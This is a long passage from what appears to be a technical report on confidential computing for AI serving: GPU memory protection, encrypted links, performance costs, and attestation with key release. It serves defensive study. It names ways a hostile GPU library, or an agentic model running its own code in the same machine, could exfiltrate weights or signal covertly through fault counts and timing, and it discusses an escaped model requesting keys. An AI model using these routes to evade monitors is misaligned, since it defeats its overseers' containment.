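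The sources differ on whether the rule covers reads as well as writes outside the region. In the abstract of NVIDIA's patent application, it covers only writes. In later passages it covers any access, and in the slides by Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud it covers both reads and writes. Reads can leak data because every read request contains an address. If a GPU program could read from the host's memory, it could send the letter A by reading location 65 and the letter B by reading location 66, and a recorder on the PCIe link would pick up the message.

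Gu and colleagues state the stricter version, but they report no attempt to break it with a GPU program. For now, the evidence for the rule is mainly NVIDIA's own descriptions. Anyone who rents a confidential H100 could test part of it by running a program that writes to an outside address.

### A hostile program on the GPU

Suppose the company serving a model installs a software library that an attacker has tampered with. The library contains a GPU program designed to copy the model's weights, unencrypted, into the host's memory, where an administrator working with the attacker will collect them.

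The program first tries to write the weights straight to an address in the host's memory. The GPU blocks the write because the compute engine running the program has already accessed the protected region, where the weights are. Next the program tries to write them to the few gigabytes of GPU memory outside the region, which the administrator could read over PCIe. The GPU blocks this write for the same reason. Finally the program has a copy engine move the weights out. The copy succeeds, but the engine encrypts the weights with a key that only the GPU and the CVM have, so the administrator can't decrypt them. According to Gu and colleagues, copy engines may also be able to move unencrypted data, but only within the region or entirely outside it.

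Code on the CPU launches GPU programs and collects their results, so the hostile library will have code running in the CVM. That code can request an ordinary copy of the weights from the GPU, which the GPU's rules allow. The copy engine encrypts the weights and the driver in the CVM decrypts them, so the library now has them unencrypted in the CVM's memory. It can then write them to a page that the CVM shares with the host, or send them over the network if the CVM has a connection.

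It would not have to steal a key, since the driver decrypts the data for any program entitled to use the GPU. The keys are also easy to obtain. Part of the driver runs inside each application's process and calls the encryption library OpenSSL. Gu and colleagues could observe the keys this part used by loading a modified copy of the library.

The relevant boundary therefore encloses both the CVM and the GPU. Data moves freely in both directions within it, and encryption on the link between them hides the data only from the host. NVIDIA intended this, since the goals that Nertney and Mandakolathur list all concern the host and basic physical attacks. The second premise of the argument for containment is that every way out passes through a monitor. GPU programs cannot write directly to the host, which removes one route around a monitor in the CVM, but the routes out of the CVM itself remain.

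Even a blocked write may leave a trace, because the host can read a pointer that advances whenever the GPU logs a memory fault. Gu and colleagues consider the risk low because faults are rare. That is reasonable for an honest program, but a hostile one could cause faults on purpose. If the GPU logs blocked writes like other faults, the administrator could read a message from their number or timing, much as Denning's program owner does by counting violations in a log.

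The IOMMU, an older mechanism, protects the host from the GPU. It checks the memory addresses that devices request and lets a GPU reach only the memory of its own virtual machine and other addresses that the hypervisor has approved. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP further limit the GPU to the pages of the CVM that the CVM has marked as shared. A provider who switches on confidential mode therefore keeps the usual defence against a GPU overwriting the memory of the host or another customer.

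Most language models never come close to breaking these rules, because a model doesn't choose memory addresses. It only produces tokens, which the GPU does not restrict.

However, a model that acts as an agent and runs code it has written is in the position of the hostile library if that code runs in the same CVM and can use the GPU. Gu and colleagues mention earlier attacks on NVIDIA GPUs, including code injection and spying through shared caches, which typically require the attacker to share an execution environment with the victim and have direct access to the GPU. An outsider would first have to break into the CVM, but the agent is already inside it. Operators who want to contain such an agent should run its code in a separate virtual machine without access to the model's GPU.

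### Why the data in GPU memory is unencrypted

The CPU encrypts a CVM's memory, but the weights in the GPU's memory are unencrypted and protected from outsiders only by access control. NVIDIA's patent application says that protected regions "may be encrypted or unencrypted". *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes the memory of confidential Hopper and Blackwell GPUs as unencrypted for the sake of speed. A GPU reads the weights again on every pass through the model, and according to the paper, encrypting the memory would slow these reads far too much.

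If a model has 70 gigabytes of weights and uses all of them for every token, the GPU has to read 1,400 gigabytes a second to generate 20 tokens a second for a single user. If the GPU's memory were encrypted, it would also have to decrypt all of that data.

NVIDIA can also rely on the memory's physical location. A server's main memory sits in sockets on the circuit board, where an attacker can get at it fairly easily. The GPU's memory is inside the same package as the processor, under several layers of wiring and protective material. Gu and colleagues note that anyone who tries to open the package runs a high risk of destroying the chip.

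Because the GPU's protected memory relies on access control without encryption, a flaw in the firewall or in signed firmware could expose the weights in directly usable form. A thief who obtains the contents of a CVM's memory, by contrast, still needs the key to decrypt them.

Jain and colleagues point out that serving software stores weights in large unbroken blocks and reads them in a predictable order, so someone with a copy of the memory can work out where each layer begins and what shape it has without help from that software. Their system, CloakLM, shuffles the weights and scatters them across the GPU's memory so that a stolen copy is harder to put back together.

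CloakLM is meant to make the weights harder to steal, and Jain and colleagues do not claim that it keeps them secret. It also assumes that the serving machine's operating system and driver are trustworthy. An attacker who can look up where the software has put each block can undo the shuffling. CloakLM therefore supplements confidential mode but would be a poor substitute for it.

### Wiping freed memory

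Unencrypted data is also harder to erase. When a CVM shuts down, the CPU can discard its key, which makes any data the CVM left in main memory unreadable. GPU memory is unencrypted, so the GPU has to overwrite the data, which engineers call scrubbing.

The largest scrub happens at reset. Once the CVM and its driver have shut down, the GPU locks itself until the host resets it. The reset wipes the memory, the GPU's internal state and all session keys. The host has to do this before it can rent the card to someone else.

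Smaller scrubs happen while the CVM is running, whenever a program frees memory. Gu and colleagues traced this process by intercepting the function that signs the driver's commands. The driver divides the freed memory into chunks, writes and signs a command to fill each chunk with zeros, and places the commands in memory that the host can see. SEC2 fetches them, checks the signatures, overwrites the chunks, and sets a flag after each one to tell the driver it has finished. After the last chunk, it flushes the GPU's caches so no copy of the old data survives there.

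The signatures stop the host from changing a command, for example to make SEC2 wipe different memory. But Gu and colleagues found that the driver does not encrypt the commands, so the host can read them and see when scrubbing takes place. They also found that the flags are unprotected, because SEC2 cannot encrypt or sign what it sends back. Newer versions of the driver create a key that could encrypt the commands but do not yet use it, which Gu and colleagues take as a hint that NVIDIA may start encrypting them.

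The second gap is potentially more serious. If the host sets the flag too early, the driver might treat a piece of memory as wiped when SEC2 has not wiped it. The host would gain nothing directly, since the old data would still be behind the firewall. But the driver might give that memory to another program in the same CVM with the previous program's data still in it. This would matter most to a service that handles many users' requests inside one CVM and relies on scrubbing to keep their data separate.

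## Encrypted links between processors

The confidential virtual machine (CVM) and the GPU communicate through memory the host can read and write. The prompt, the answer and the model's weights all pass through this memory, and encryption hides their contents from the host. The messages that coordinate the work have weaker protection, and some, such as SEC2's completion flag, have none.

### One transfer from the CVM to the GPU

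Suppose the lawyer's contract has arrived in the CVM, and the driver has to send the contract's tokens to the GPU. The driver and the GPU must first agree on a key that the host does not have, even though the host can see every message they exchange to do so.

The processors agree on an encryption key through SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard that lets devices inside a computer identify themselves and open encrypted sessions. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the session includes a Diffie-Hellman key exchange. Each side chooses a secret number, computes a public value from it and sends only the public value. Each then combines its own secret with the other side's public value, and both get the same result. The host sees the two public values but has no practical way to compute the result from them.

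The exchange doesn't prove who is at the other end, so a host could still pose as the GPU. To rule this out, the CVM has to check the GPU's certificates, which is part of attestation.

The exchange produces a master secret, from which the driver and the GPU derive all the keys for the session. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys for the H100: six for the GSP, six for SEC2 and 32 for the eight copy engines. Each copy engine has four keys because applications and drivers use different keys, with one for each direction. If both directions shared a key, the host could try to send the CVM's own messages back to it as if they came from the GPU.

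The contract then crosses in five steps:

1. Software in the CVM encrypts the tokens with AES-GCM, a standard cipher, using the key for this direction and a counter. The cipher also produces an authentication tag, a short code that depends on the key, the counter and every bit of the encrypted data.
2. The software copies the encrypted tokens and the tag into the staging buffer.
3. A copy engine on the GPU fetches both over PCIe.
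4. The copy engine computes the tag again with its own copy of the key and its own counter. If the two tags differ, the transfer fails with an error.
5. If they match, the copy engine places the decrypted tokens in the protected region, and both sides advance their counters.

The tag is necessary because encryption alone doesn't prevent tampering. With this type of cipher, flipping one bit of the encrypted data flips the same bit of the decrypted data. Without the tag, a host could change a number at a known position in the buffer without being able to read it.

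The counter, which cryptographers call an initialization vector, makes the same text look different each time it crosses. It also defeats replay, in which an attacker records a valid message and sends it again. If the host records Monday's contract and puts it in the buffer on Tuesday in place of a new one, the GPU checks Monday's tag against Tuesday's counter, and the check fails. If the host deletes a message instead, the two counters no longer match and the next message fails. The host can still break a connection that has this protection, but it cannot alter the traffic without detection.

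AES-GCM becomes unsafe if two messages share both a key and a counter value, so the software has to replace the key before the counter runs out. NVIDIA (2025) warns in its release notes that running out will crash an application in the multi-GPU mode for Hopper. Presumably only some of the counter field's 96 bits count messages, since counting through all its values at a billion messages a second would take about 2.5 trillion years.

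That mode could not replace keys during a session, and neither could Blackwell GPUs at the time. NVIDIA's remedy was to restart the CVM. The risk described in the notes is that an attacker with full access to the host could record encrypted traffic and try to break it later. If a model served users for months without a restart, such an attacker could collect a great deal of traffic encrypted with the same keys.

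### Six routes and what they expose

The five steps describe how bulk data moves, but the driver also sends management, page-moving and wiping commands to the GPU and receives fault reports and completion signals from it. Much of this software is older than confidential computing, and NVIDIA had to adapt each part separately. Gu and colleagues found six routes between the CVM and their H100 and examined each one.

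| Route | What the protection covers | What stays exposed | Proposed fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Contents of commands and replies | Queue positions, message headers and a table of memory addresses | Encrypt these as well |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | The data | The time each transfer takes, which depends on its size | Make all requests take equally long, or add random delays |
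| Reports of GPU memory faults | The reports | A pointer that advances with each fault | None; they rate the risk as low |
| Unified memory, which moves pages between CPU and GPU | Page-moving commands, their queues and their completion signals | The queue and completion signals of the SEC2 channel that sets up the route | Encrypt these as well |
| Wiping of freed memory | Commands are signed, so the host cannot change them | The commands and the completion signals | Stronger protection for the channel |
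| CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running GPU programs | Unknown in detail | Unknown | Encrypt or sign everything that crosses PCIe |

The first route has the clearest leak. The driver and the GSP exchange commands through two queues in shared memory, and a table lists the address of every page in those queues. An attacker on the host has to find this table among many gigabytes of memory, which is easy because the table's first entry is its own address. The attacker reads the start of each 4,096-byte page and looks for one that begins with that page's address. The remaining 128 entries point to the queue headers and every message slot.

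The host still cannot read the contents of the messages, but their headers are unencrypted. The headers show which messages are waiting, the sequence number of each and how many slots it fills. Gu and colleagues say that for messages that fill more than one slot, the number of slots identifies the type of command with high accuracy. The host can therefore roughly follow what the driver is doing.

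The host can also write to this memory. By changing the read and write positions, it might make the GSP skip, repeat or reorder commands. Gu and colleagues infer this from the layout of the queue and do not report carrying out such an attack. Each message has a sequence number and a tag, so the GSP may reject a repeated command. Their result is best read as a missing safeguard, and someone still has to test whether it can be exploited.

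Protecting a queue properly takes a lot of work, as unified memory shows. On an ordinary machine, the driver writes commands to memory that the GPU can read, and the GPU runs them. In confidential mode, neither processor can reach the other's protected memory, so the driver first sends SEC2 a set of signed commands that create 16 launch channels inside the protected region. Each channel alternates between running a fixed command, which fetches and decrypts the next instruction, and running that instruction, which decrypts and starts the work of moving pages. A partner channel resets the channel for the next round.

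Only the first stage is exposed. The host could point SEC2 to a different set of commands, but SEC2 checks signatures and should refuse any that the driver did not sign.

To study the timing leak, Gu and colleagues recorded all 4,394 transfers through the GSP during the life of one CVM. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, while those of 4,096 bytes took clearly longer. An observer can therefore tell a large transfer from a small one. This reveals little by itself but could add to what the observer learns from other signals.

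The CUDA route matters most and has the least evidence. It carries the weights, the prompts and the GPU programs, and the software that handles it is closed. Gu and colleagues could see this software collect keys for SEC2 and the copy engines, but not how it uses them, so their account of how CUDA protects the data is, as they say, reasoned speculation.

A later test supports part of it. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) monitored the decryption function in the CVM while a GPU sent the CVM 8.25 gibibytes of data. They counted 17,505 calls, which decrypted 8.44 gibibytes, so bulk data seems to leave the GPU encrypted. The test doesn't cover the small structures that tell the GPU which program to run and with what settings.

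An administrator who watched all six routes on the lawyer's server would learn when the GPU was busy, when programs freed memory, and roughly how much data went each way, because encryption does not hide length. The administrator would not see the contract's text. As with memory faults, a hostile workload could produce these signals on purpose.

Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA. They tested driver versions 550 and 570, and NVIDIA may have closed some of the gaps since.

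### Encrypting NVLink

A model that runs on several GPUs also sends activations between them over NVLink. GPUs could protect this traffic with staging buffers too. Each pair would share a key. The sender would place encrypted data in the small unprotected part of GPU memory, and the receiver would copy it and decrypt it into its own protected region. Large models require many of these transfers per token, so the delays add up.

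NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode for Hopper assigns eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them to a single CVM. The mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs, but NVIDIA removed encryption from NVLink to improve performance. Anyone who can tap the links or switches inside the server can therefore read the activations. Tapping them requires physical access to the machine, so the mode still protects against an attacker who controls only the host's software.

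Blackwell GPUs have encryption hardware in the NVLink connection. NVIDIA's white paper described the feature in August 2025, but that month's release notes still limited a CVM to one GPU. A user in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* found that NVLink did not appear in a confidential machine with eight GPUs. A user later confirmed in the same thread that eight B200s worked with full NVLink encryption on driver version 590.

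By 2026 the feature was in general use. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential containers, a tested setup for running protected workloads on a cluster, list multi-GPU support for the B200 and, from version 1.1.0, the B300. A CVM that uses more than one GPU must have every GPU in the server. If a model runs on several GPUs, an operator who wants a second model to monitor it from a separate CVM with its own GPU therefore needs another server.

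Rubin extends link encryption to the 72 GPUs in a rack. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch — again* lists eleven cloud providers that are adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave, though they may not have deployed it yet. The measurements of encrypted NVLink discussed below all come from Blackwell servers with eight GPUs or fewer.

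### Direct access without a staging buffer

Staging buffers exist because the CPU blocks the GPU from reading the CVM's private memory. A newer standard, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), removes that restriction for devices that the CVM has accepted as trusted. Intel CPUs implement it as TDX Connect, and AMD CPUs as SEV-TIO.

A trusted component on the CPU side first uses SPDM again to check the device's identity and firmware. The two ends then switch on Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), which encrypts all traffic on the PCIe link in hardware. The device locks its configuration and reports it, and the CVM makes the final decision to accept or refuse the device. Once accepted, the GPU can read and write the CVM's private memory directly. Messages on the link carry a T-bit, which distinguishes trusted traffic from ordinary traffic, and the IOMMU confines each device to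 the memory of its own CVM.

TDISP would close several gaps in the table because queue headers and completion signals would no longer have to be kept in shared memory. Gu and colleagues add that programmers would no longer have to decide item by item what to encrypt, a process that left some items unprotected.

The drawback of TDISP is a larger trusted computing base. A faulty or malicious GPU could reach the CVM's private memory, whereas today it can reach only the pages that the CVM has shared.

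Confidential mode currently blocks GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card exchange data with GPU memory without going through the CPU. Everything the model sends to another machine over the network therefore has to pass through software in the CVM, where a monitor can inspect it. Asad and Grunseid expect that TDISP on both the GPU and the network card would restore the direct path. This would make transfers faster, but it would also let data leave the GPU by a route that a monitor on the CPU could not inspect.

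None of this is in ordinary use yet. Linux added basic support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, released in February 2026. Later that month, Kardashevskiy (2026), in *[PATCH kernel 0/9] PCI/TSM*, submitted code for the second of four planned phases on AMD processors. Direct access to private memory is planned for the third phase. Developers also have to solve practical problems, such as how to re-establish trust when a virtual machine moves to different hardware. The Linux Plumbers Conference's *Discussion* (2025) included that problem on its agenda.

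Gu and colleagues found that the notes for NVIDIA's driver version 590 listed only staging buffers for Hopper and Blackwell. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping on their system.

| Protection | Latest known status |
|---|---|
| Encrypted staging buffers over PCIe | In use on Hopper and Blackwell |
| Encrypted NVLink, up to eight GPUs | In use on B200 and B300; absent on Hopper |
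| Encrypted NVLink across a rack | Part of Vera Rubin NVL72, in full production in 2026 |
| TDISP with direct access to private memory | In development; not shipping on the Blackwell system tested in June 2026 |

### What the encryption costs

Operators will switch protection off if it slows their models too much. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the confidential-computing vendor Confidential.ai, ran the most detailed tests of this slowdown. They ran each workload twice on one server with eight B200s and an Intel CPU, once with confidential mode and TDX on and once with both off.

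In tests, arithmetic on the GPU ran at almost full speed, as expected, since it works on unencrypted data. The slowdown occurs at the links, and much of it comes from launches. A launch is a command from the CPU telling the GPU to run one program. It took 3.45 microseconds in ordinary mode and 15.7 in confidential mode.

A language model can need many launches for every token. Asad and Grunseid built a simplified model with 36 layers and five matrix multiplications per layer. Including the output layer, it needs 181 launches for each decode step, which produces one more token for each of eight requests.

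| How the CPU launches the step | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 181 separate launches | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 3,714 µs |
| One CUDA graph | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 89 µs |

A CUDA graph is a recording of the whole sequence, which the CPU can start with a single command. In confidential mode, the step takes 2.4 times as long with separate launches but only 4 per cent longer with a graph.

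Asad and Grunseid estimate the extra time per step as the number of launches times 12 microseconds. For the simplified model, that gives 181 × 12 = 2,172 microseconds, less than three-fifths of the measured difference of 3,714 microseconds, which works out to about 20 per launch. In another test, with all eight GPUs in the confidential machine, a launch took about 31 microseconds, and they advise treating 12 as a minimum.

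The formula fits better for vLLM, a widely used serving program. It gives 2.22 milliseconds of extra time per step (185 launches at 12 microseconds each), and the actual figure was 2.28. The number of launches clearly drives the extra time, but the formula gives only a rough estimate of it.

The cause of the delay is also less certain than they suggest. They attribute it to the encrypted command channel to the GSP, but Gu and colleagues, whom they cite in support, could not see how CUDA launches programs and thought SEC2 might be involved.

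Serving software can add to the slowdown. Normally it copies each new token to the CPU while the GPU works on the next one, but in confidential mode the GPU has to wait for the copy to finish. On one B200 running the unmodified serving program SGLang, this wait cut the throughput of an 8-billion-parameter model by 34 to 39 per cent. Moving the copy to a separate worker thread removes most of the wait. With that change and full CUDA graphs, a different, larger model lost less than 1 per cent in most tests and 6.5 per cent in the worst.

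When a system uses several GPUs, encrypting the NVLink connections between them adds overhead that software cannot remove. Encryption reduced the bandwidth of direct copies between GPUs by 11 to 18 per cent and made small writes about four times slower. Asad and Grunseid report a 10 per cent loss for all-reduce, an operation in which the GPUs add up their partial results. However, their figures of 185 gigabytes per second without encryption and 156 with it give a loss of nearly 16 per cent.

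The effect on users depends on how much the GPUs communicate. When Asad and Grunseid split a 229-billion-parameter model across eight GPUs, throughput fell by about 3 per cent. Across four GPUs, which exchange less data, it fell by 1.5 per cent. These figures are for prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 2,048. With answers of 256 tokens, the loss on eight GPUs was 14 per cent, because processing the prompt involves heavy traffic between GPUs and takes up a larger share of the total time when the answer is short.

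GPUs exchange data throughout training. With confidential computing on, training steps took 11 to 13 per cent longer on eight GPUs. Asad and Grunseid give an overall figure of 10 to 13 per cent, but that range leaves out their worst result, a run with 8-bit numbers that took 24 per cent longer.

Copies between the CPU and the GPU slow down the most. Encryption runs on a single CPU core per GPU and reaches about 10 gigabytes per second. One test measured 3.5 gigabytes per second, compared with 51.6 without protection. At those encrypted speeds, filling a B200's 183 gigabytes takes 18 to 52 seconds instead of less than four. The slowdown hardly matters for weights, which the server loads once. It matters more for moving the key-value cache to main memory, which Asad and Grunseid advise against, and it would also limit a monitor that copied many activations to the CPU for inspection.

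Their low figures for serving agree with a 2026 benchmark by NVIDIA, which also has a product to sell. Outside groups measured larger losses.

| Source | Hardware | Effect on serving throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, tuned | Four or eight B200s | 1.5 to 3% lower |
| NVIDIA, tuned | B300 server | 1.0 to 7.5% lower |
| Asad and Grunseid, untuned | One B200 | 34 to 39% lower |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | 15.0 and 17.5% lower |
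| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | Overhead of 62.8% for single requests, 35.0% for batches of 64 |

In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) of Anonym, a part of Mozilla, tested two models on a rented cloud machine. With confidential computing on, the first token took 22 to 28 per cent longer to arrive. Throughput fell by 15.0 and 17.5 per cent relative to normal operation. The paper reports these drops as 17.7 and 21.1 per cent because it divides by the confidential throughput instead of the normal throughput. The larger model also reached its limit at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15 to 25 per cent more capacity.

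Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, compared an ordinary virtual machine with a confidential one, using an 8-billion-parameter model. For batches of 64, the time between tokens was 35.2 per cent longer on the confidential one, which corresponds to about a quarter less throughput. The paper's percentages may use the confidential figure as the base, however. Some of the researchers work for Scontain, a confidential-computing vendor with no obvious interest in making the overhead look large.

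These results are compatible with the low ones. A fixed overhead per launch slows small models and small batches most, because each step is short, and Schambach and colleagues found that the overhead shrank as batches grew. Their results and those of Wang and colleagues also come from the older Hopper generation, and neither group reports using the changes that Asad and Grunseid found decisive. Wang and colleagues did not profile the system, so they cannot say which part of it caused the loss.

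An operator who switches on confidential mode with standard software should therefore plan for a loss of 15 to 40 per cent. The 1 to 3 per cent figure is achievable on Blackwell with patched software, CUDA graphs and long answers, but so far the evidence for it comes from tests by companies that sell the technology.

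## Attestation and key release: deciding which machine may receive data and weights

Before the confidential virtual machine (CVM) sends weights to the GPU, it needs proof that the host is not posing as the GPU. A remote customer needs similar proof that the CVM is not an ordinary virtual machine, which the host could read. Attestation gives each of them signed evidence of what it is communicating with. In key release, the owner of the weights or data sends them encrypted and hands over the key only if the evidence meets the owner's policy.

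### How a GPU proves its identity

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a secret key into fuses on each GPU. The key is unique to the chip, and nobody can change it. Gu and colleagues infer from NVIDIA's patents that only SEC2, the GPU's secure processor, can read the key. NVIDIA also issues a certificate for each chip, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to that chip.

The GPU signs reports with an attestation key, not with the fused key itself. It derives this second key pair from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware. Altered firmware would therefore result in a different key and could not produce signatures valid under the original key.

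Five certificates connect the attestation key to NVIDIA:

| Certificate | Supplied by | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | GPU | Holds the public key for checking reports; signed with the chip's fused key |
| Device identity | GPU | Identifies this chip as a genuine NVIDIA GPU |
| Provisioner | Driver | Belongs to the NVIDIA authority that signs device certificates |
| Model | Driver | Links the provisioner certificate to the root |
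| Root | Driver, but the verifier uses its own copy | The starting point that the verifier trusts |

By intercepting the software involved, Gu and colleagues traced how a verifier, a program inside the CVM, checks an H100:

1. The verifier collects the five certificates. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy, because a tampered driver could supply a false one.
2. It checks the signatures along the chain and asks an NVIDIA online service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
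3. It requests a report from the GPU and checks the signature.
4. It reads the driver and firmware versions from the report, downloads NVIDIA's reference values for those versions, and checks NVIDIA's signature on them.
5. It compares the report's measurements with the reference values.

The attestation report has 64 measurement records, each with a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. If a record doesn't match any permitted value, the GPU fails the check. If every record matches, the user can set the GPU to "ready".

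NVIDIA makes the chip, signs the certificates, runs the revocation service and publishes the reference values. With attestation, a customer therefore no longer has to trust the host, but still has to trust NVIDIA. Attestation also depends on the signing keys staying secret, and in 2025 the TEE.fail attack showed that someone with physical access to a server can extract such keys and forge reports.

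### Pairing it with the CVM's report

The GPU's records describe its firmware and settings but not the software in the CVM. The verifier runs inside the CVM, so a dishonest host could start a different virtual machine with a fake verifier that approves any GPU. To rule this out, the customer needs a second report, signed by the CPU, with measurements of the software the CVM started with.

In NVIDIA's design for confidential containers, one outside service checks both the CPU's and the GPU's attestation reports. An agent in the CVM gathers the reports and sends them to a key broker, which passes them to the attestation service. That service compares the measurements with known good values and can use NVIDIA's or Intel's services to check the parts each company made. If the reports pass, the agent receives a token and exchanges it for the model's decryption key.

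Both reports also have to be recent, or a host could change the machine and replay its old report. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, lists this "freshness" as a separate security goal. The verifier usually ensures it by sending a new random number each time, which the hardware must include in the signed report.

### From proof to key

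The reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic shows how a model owner can use this evidence. The owner encrypts the weights and can then keep them in ordinary cloud storage. The program in the trusted execution environment (TEE) is a loader that can run many different models. It contains no secrets, because anyone who obtained a copy could extract them. Its only connection to the outside is a predefined tunnel to the host, which fetches files and forwards messages.

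The weights then become usable in six steps:

1. The loader copies the encrypted weights into the TEE.
2. It creates a one-time key pair and obtains an attestation document that includes the public key.
3. It sends the document to a key service, with the host forwarding the message.
4. The key service checks the document's signature and compares the measurements with its policy.
5. If they match, the service encrypts the weights' decryption key with the one-time public key and sends it back.
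6. The loader recovers the key with its private key, which has never left the TEE, and decrypts the weights.

The signed document includes the one-time public key because the host forwards every message. If the key were sent separately, the host could replace it with its own and read the reply. The hardware signs the key as part of the document, so replacing it would invalidate the signature.

Many systems also use envelope encryption, in which one key encrypts the weights and a second key, which stays in the key service, encrypts the first. The loader sends the encrypted key to the service along with its attestation document, and the service decrypts the key. The service therefore handles only a short key, rather than a thousand-gigabyte file of weights.

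Releasing the key only to machines that pass the policy supports the first premise of the argument for containment, that the model computes only inside the protected environment. A thief who copies the encrypted file can't run it on another machine unless that machine also passes the policy. The thief could still keep the file in case someone later breaks the cipher or the key service, an attack that Pattern Labs and Anthropic call "harvest now, decrypt later". If the owner has not sealed the weights from the start, unencrypted copies may be left over from training. These would be easier to steal, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying them once the encrypted version is ready.

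After step 6, security depends on the software inside. In NVIDIA's design, the AI container receives the decryption key in readable form. Any other code in that container might be able to read the key, including code that the model has written and run. A thief with the key and a copy of the encrypted file could decrypt the file without passing attestation.

### Where to keep the key service

Whoever controls the key service can release the key to any machine, so the service's location matters as much as its policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three options for where to run it.

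| Location | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's key service, in the model owner's account | Convenient, and may already support attestation | The provider, or an intruder in the account, can change the policy |
| A machine that belongs to the model owner | The provider cannot change the policy | The owner has to build the service, secure the connection to it and check attestation documents correctly |
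| Inside the TEE that runs the model | The key never leaves the TEE | Hard to build, and the key may not survive a restart |

They illustrate the first risk with an intruder who takes over an administrator's account at Amazon's cloud service. The intruder finds the encrypted weights in storage, looks up which key protects them, and edits the policy to allow decryption from the intruder's own account, all without attacking the TEE. More generally, if a software policy can grant access, everyone allowed to edit that policy effectively has the key.

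The second option removes this risk but requires the owner to do difficult engineering. If the owner's service checks signatures incorrectly, an attacker could load a malicious program and still receive the key.

The third option is the most secure and the least practical. Some virtual-machine TEEs have no permanent storage, so the key exists only in encrypted memory and is lost when the machine shuts down. A company with hundreds of servers would also need a way to share the key among them. The TEEs could attest to one another, but that amounts to repeating key release between machines.

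Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every decryption, wherever the key service runs. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the service offline except when a server needs to load the weights. While offline, the service could not answer an unexpected request for the key, whether from a thief or an escaped model.

### User data and secret tests

The same exchange can protect what users send. Before sending the contract, the lawyer's browser can check an attestation document from the TEE and encrypt the contract with the public key in that document, so only the TEE can read the contract. Alternatively, the law firm can encrypt the contract with a key held in its own key service, which releases the key only to an approved TEE.

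Many services instead decrypt the user's text at the edge of the provider's network and forward it to the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the provider can then read the text, so encrypting it again on the way into the TEE adds no protection. A service may therefore protect its weights with a TEE while leaving its users' prompts readable to the provider.

The questions on a safety test need to be kept from the model's developer, which could otherwise train the model on them and make the results worthless. But the developer may not want to give the tester its weights. Key release can address both problems. Both sides encrypt their material and release their keys only to a test program that both have inspected. The program runs the model on the questions and outputs a score. *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a guide from the American research organisation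 RAND, refers readers to work on this idea titled *Attestable Audits*.

The test program still has to keep the correct answers away from the model, for instance by grading in a separate process. It also has to keep the model's full responses inside, because they may repeat the questions. Even the score reveals some information about the correct answers. A test of 100 questions has 101 possible scores, so each run can leak at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits. If each question has four options, the correct answers contain up to 200 bits, so a developer who submitted models built to extract them would need at least 31 runs. The tester can prevent this by setting its key service to release the key only a few times.

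### When the evidence is valid but the system is unsafe

Attestation cannot rule out bugs in the approved program, and NVIDIA lists application vulnerabilities among the things its confidential containers do not protect against. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attack called "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave", in which the attacker deliberately runs an old loader with a known flaw. If the loader's measurement is still on the approved list, the key service releases the key, and the attacker uses the flaw to take the weights. The remedy is to remove the old measurement from the list as soon as the flaw is known.

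A smaller program is easier to inspect. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise starting from an empty container image and adding only the libraries that the loader needs. But a program that serves a large model usually comes with a Linux kernel and a machine-learning library such as PyTorch, and a bug in any of these could expose the weights.

Code can also leak the weights without a bug in the ordinary sense. RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) gives the example of a function that returns one weight at a time. A single call reveals almost nothing, but a program can call the function until it has the whole model. Reviewers therefore have to consider what many calls could do together, as well as what each call does.

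**Approved code that changes after launch.** A CVM's attestation report usually covers only the software present when the machine started. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes the problem this creates for the company, which runs many containers inside one CVM and starts them after the CVM has launched. Two groups of containers on the same machine have identical reports even if they run different programs. If the key broker checked only those reports, any program on the machine could obtain another program's secrets.

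NVIDIA's design avoids the mix-up by giving each group of containers its own small virtual machine. But the container images arrive after launch, so something has to check them before they run.

Runtime measurement deals with later changes. Trusted software inside the CVM hashes each new program before starting it and adds the hash to a special register:

**new register value = Hash(old register value, hash of the new program)**

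Software can extend this register but cannot set it to a value of its choice, so a malicious program can't remove the record of its own loading. In Confidential AI's system, the key broker also checks the program's settings, so the approved program with different settings can obtain the encrypted weights but not the key.

Runtime measurement can miss an attack because it records only what the trusted software loads. An attacker who takes over a running program may load nothing new, which leaves the register unchanged. The key service also cannot take back a key it has already released.

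**A binary that does not match its source.** People review source code, but the hardware measures the binary, the file that a compiler makes from it. Whoever builds the binary could add a few lines that send out the weights or the users' data. The parties can detect this with a reproducible build, in which the same source always produces exactly the same file. Each party builds the program and compares the result with the published binary. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that every stage must be reproducible, including compiling the program, making the container image and packaging it for the TEE.

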